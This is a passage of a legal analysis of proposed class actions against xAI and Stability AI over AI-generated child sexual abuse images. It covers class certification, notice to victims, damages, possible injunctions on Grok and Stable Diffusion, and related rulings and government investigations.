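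Differences in damages alone don't defeat class certification in the Ninth Circuit, and the fixed award of $150,000 would reduce those differences. But the size of the award also weakens the case for a class action, which is most useful when each claim is too small to pay for a lawyer. A victim with a $150,000 claim, plus legal fees if she wins, can probably find one, so xAI could argue that each victim should control her own case. The plaintiffs answer that many victims don't know the images exist and that others will never sue alone.

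### Finding the victims without exposing them again

Rule 23 requires individual notice to every member of a damages class whom the parties can identify through reasonable effort. In a consumer case, that often means emailing the company's customers. In this case, the customers include the offenders, and the class consists of the people in the photos, whose names xAI may not know.

Difficulty identifying class members doesn't necessarily prevent certification. In *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs don't have to show an easy way to identify members before a court certifies the class. Someone still has to identify them before they can be paid.

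xAI's CyberTipline reports are an obvious place to start. Police sometimes identify the child in a reported file, and a neutral administrator could ask them or NCMEC to pass on a notice. Neither xAI nor the plaintiffs' lawyers would then need a list of names. This would miss every victim whom police never identified. Running face recognition over Grok's logs would find more of them, but it would also require someone to build a searchable collection of abused children's faces.

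Notice mailed to a girl's home could reach a relative who made the images, or could be how she learns about them. A judge might therefore prefer public advertising that directs people to a confidential phone line, and have specialists contact the victims police have already identified.

Claimants also can't submit the image as proof, because sending or keeping CSAM is generally a crime, even for a lawsuit. They could instead submit the ordinary photo and a letter from the police. An authorised organisation could compare file identifiers without giving anyone else a copy.

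Some victims will never have known about the images, and xAI may argue they suffered no harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that every class member must have a concrete injury to recover damages. The Court excluded people whose misleading credit files had never left the company. The plaintiffs can respond that Grok allegedly sent each image to the user, so someone other than xAI received it.

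Stability AI probably has no logs from which to start identifying members of the class against it. A girl who finds an altered photo of herself may not know whether she belongs to that class until someone investigates the app that altered it.

### A class for an injunction, or for single issues

In March the lawyers pleaded two fallback options in case the judge refuses a damages class.

Rule 23(b)(2) allows a class that seeks only a court order, if the defendant has treated all class members in the same general way. Lieff Cabraser argued that xAI's decision to "eschew industry standard guardrails" affected everyone alike. With this type of class, the judge wouldn't have to weigh common issues against individual ones, and the parties might not have to notify each member. But the class could not recover individual damages, which *Dukes* bars under this part of the rule. The plaintiffs could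 still pursue their own damages.

Rule 23(c)(4) lets a judge certify a class on particular issues. For example, one jury could decide whether xAI designed Grok carelessly, and each victim could then prove causation and harm separately. The Ninth Circuit accepted in *Valentino v. Carter-Wallace* (1996) that a judge can do this even when individual questions predominate in the case as a whole. But it vacated the class certification in that case, which concerned an epilepsy drug, because the trial judge had not explained why a class action was the better method.

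An issues class could still be worth having, since a finding of negligence would put heavy pressure on xAI to settle, but thousands of victims would have to come forward for the later stage. A single-issue trial against Stability AI might decide whether loosening the filter on one version was negligent, though that wouldn't help a plaintiff who can't show that her image came from that version.

### The remedies the plaintiffs want

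In the March complaint, the plaintiffs asked for damages, an injunction, restitution, disgorgement (handing over wrongful profits) and legal costs. Disgorgement looks unlikely because the plaintiffs never paid xAI for the images.

Punitive damages could exceed the fixed awards, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages will satisfy due process. If the five plaintiffs received $150,000 each, a court applying that ratio would cap punitive damages at about $6.75 million (9 × $750,000). Damages on that scale would be minor for a company of xAI's size, but class certification or a large award for Jane Doe 4's actual losses would make them significant.

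To get an injunction, a plaintiff has to show that she is likely to be harmed again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could seek damages but not an order restricting chokeholds, because he couldn't show that police would probably choke him again. Jane Doe 1 fears that the suspect is still making images of her, and strangers have the files that he and the other offenders traded. The plaintiffs would need evidence that one of those people is likely to use Grok or a Stability AI model to make more images of them.

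Class certification would also affect how broad an injunction could be. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court said that an injunction should go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If the case covers only five people, xAI could offer to block edits of just their faces. A certified class would give the judge a much stronger reason to order changes to the whole product.

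### What an order could do to each company's models

In March the lawyers asked the court to stop xAI from engaging in "the illegal conduct alleged". That is too vague for an injunction, because Rule 65 requires a judge to describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail. A workable order against xAI might require it to

- refuse to sexualise uploaded photos of children,
- check finished images before sending them,
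- close accounts that keep making forbidden requests, and
- give NCMEC the IP address of the session in which a user made the images.

The judge could appoint an outside monitor to inspect failure rates and samples of blocked requests. A rule against sexualising any real person's photo would be easier to test than one limited to photos of children, because the monitor could use photos of consenting adults. But it would also restrict more lawful speech.

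A court could order Stability AI to stop distributing certain versions of Stable Diffusion, filter the training data for new models and change any online service it runs. The order couldn't restore a filter to a file on someone else's computer. Rule 65 binds the defendant, its agents and people who knowingly act together with them, so the order wouldn't bind an unrelated person who downloaded Stable Diffusion in 2022.

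Stability AI could therefore argue that an injunction would not help the three Tennessee plaintiffs. The plaintiffs could answer that app makers want newer models that produce better pictures, so safer releases would gradually reduce the risk. That argument is plausible, but a judge may not find it specific enough. Damages may be the better remedy against a maker of open-weight models, because the prospect of paying them encourages the company to be careful before release.

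Neither order would remove images already circulating. The Take It Down Act, a federal law passed in 2025, requires many online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That person has to know where the image is first, so the law is little help with files that people trade in private groups.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

The Jane Does' case has no publicly reported ruling on the merits, class-certification schedule or trial date. When they sued on March 16, their lawyers asked the court to treat the case as related to an earlier one, according to AI Law Wiki's *Doe v X.AI Corp*. As of April, the court had not assigned a judge and xAI had not responded.

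The wiki did not name the earlier case, but the January suit over Grok deepfakes is the most likely candidate. The Northern District of California normally assigns related cases to the judge who has the oldest one, who here would be P. Casey Pitts. Public reports don't confirm that he now has the Jane Does' case. Even if he does, the cases remain separate unless a judge consolidates them.

Several law firms have also sought control of the litigation, as rivals or together. *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (O'Brien, August 26, 2026) reported that two firms, apparently Lieff Cabraser and Beasley Allen, had asked to lead the San Jose litigation. Berger Montague, which filed the January suit, says a court has named it interim class counsel. It also lists an October 26 headline from a legal newspaper reporting that four firms would lead the "Grok Deepfake Litigation".

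Interim counsel represent a proposed class before certification, deal with the defendants and prepare the main filings. The October appointment suggests that the court is coordinating several suits, but it is unclear whether the appointment covers the Jane Does or their claims against Stability AI. If it does, the lawyers may file a joint complaint that replaces the July one. Stability AI would then be an unusual defendant, because the litigation is named after xAI's chatbot.

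### The January suit and its two procedural rulings

The January case, *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, No. 5:26-cv-00772, mainly concerns altered images that Grok posted publicly on X. Watwe reported that the original complaint proposed a nationwide class and a South Carolina subclass, and that its claims included defamation and intrusion into private affairs. MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026) described an amended complaint over such images in May.

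By September there were four plaintiffs, according to KQED. Three, including one man, use X and say that Grok altered photos they had posted in the first days of January. The fourth, South Carolina Roe, is the woman who accuses her father of altering her childhood photos, and those images did not appear on X.

xAI has tried to make the plaintiffs use their real names. In May it argued that they had not shown that they needed pseudonyms to protect their privacy, as Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* recounts. Federal courts normally expect plaintiffs to give their names. The Ninth Circuit's test, from *Does I thru XXIII v. Advanced Textile* (2000), weighs the need for anonymity against the public interest and any unfairness to the other side. It looks at how severe the threatened harm is, whether the fear is reasonable and how vulnerable the person is to retaliation.

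*XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that on July 30 the judge let the plaintiffs remain anonymous and found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable. The Jane Does should have an even stronger argument, since some were still minors when they sued and the Tennessee files circulated with girls' first names and their school's name. Anonymity from the public wouldn't stop xAI from learning their names in confidence, and it may need those names to search its records.

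xAI also wanted to move the case to northern Texas, where X's terms of service have told users to sue since November 2024. The company said that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" on an update notice twice and had kept using their accounts. It added that three judges in the same California district had already enforced the clause.

The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not said which plaintiff saw which. They also objected that xAI was relying on terms X had revised during the lawsuit. The man from New Jersey had opened his account in 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to later changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of a district that doesn't include its headquarters was a form of "judge shopping".

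On September 28 Pitts refused to move the case or pause it, Law360 reported. The public summary of his ruling doesn't give his reasons. In August, another California federal judge had also refused to move a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas. That judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't make the terms conspicuous enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

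These rulings come from other cases, to which Stability AI is not a party, and they don't bind the judge in the Jane Does' case. They suggest that xAI would struggle to move that case to Texas, particularly because the claims don't depend on the plaintiffs' own use of Grok or X. Stability AI could argue instead that a California court has no power over a company based in London. Getty Images sued the company in Delaware in 2023, got stuck in a dispute over jurisdiction, and refiled in Northern California in 2025.

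The refusal to pause the January suit may be less useful to the Jane Does. xAI had asked Pitts to wait for related criminal proceedings, and described the arrest of South Carolina Roe's father in its motion. The Jane Does have brought a trafficking claim, and under § 1595 a court "shall" pause such a suit during a criminal case over the same events in which the plaintiff is the victim. A separate law, 18 U.S.C. § 3509(k), requires a similar pause in some suits over injuries to children.

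If prosecutions over the images of Jane Does 1, 2, 3 or 5 are still pending, xAI could use those laws to seek a delay. The plaintiffs could argue that the men's crimes and the company's design decisions are separate events, or they could drop the trafficking claim, which is weak anyway. Jane Doe 4 shouldn't face this obstacle, because her stepfather's death ended the case against him.

### The August suit and government action

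A survivor of childhood sexual abuse filed another proposed class action against xAI in San Jose on August 26. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and used Grok to generate new CSAM with her likeness, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). She wants the court to order xAI to destroy all the CSAM it allegedly generated. xAI would probably have to preserve some of it for the police and the courts first, and deleting the files wouldn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them. The Federal Trade Commission addressed that problem in a 2021 settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

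Governments can seek orders against xAI without certifying a class. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026, and Virginia and Oregon sued in November. KQED reported that European regulators are also investigating. Michigan Public reported that countries including Indonesia, Malaysia and the UK opened investigations or imposed temporary bans after the wave of altered images. A state could win changes to Grok before any judge decides whether the Jane Does may represent other victims, but those changes alone wouldn't compensate the victims.
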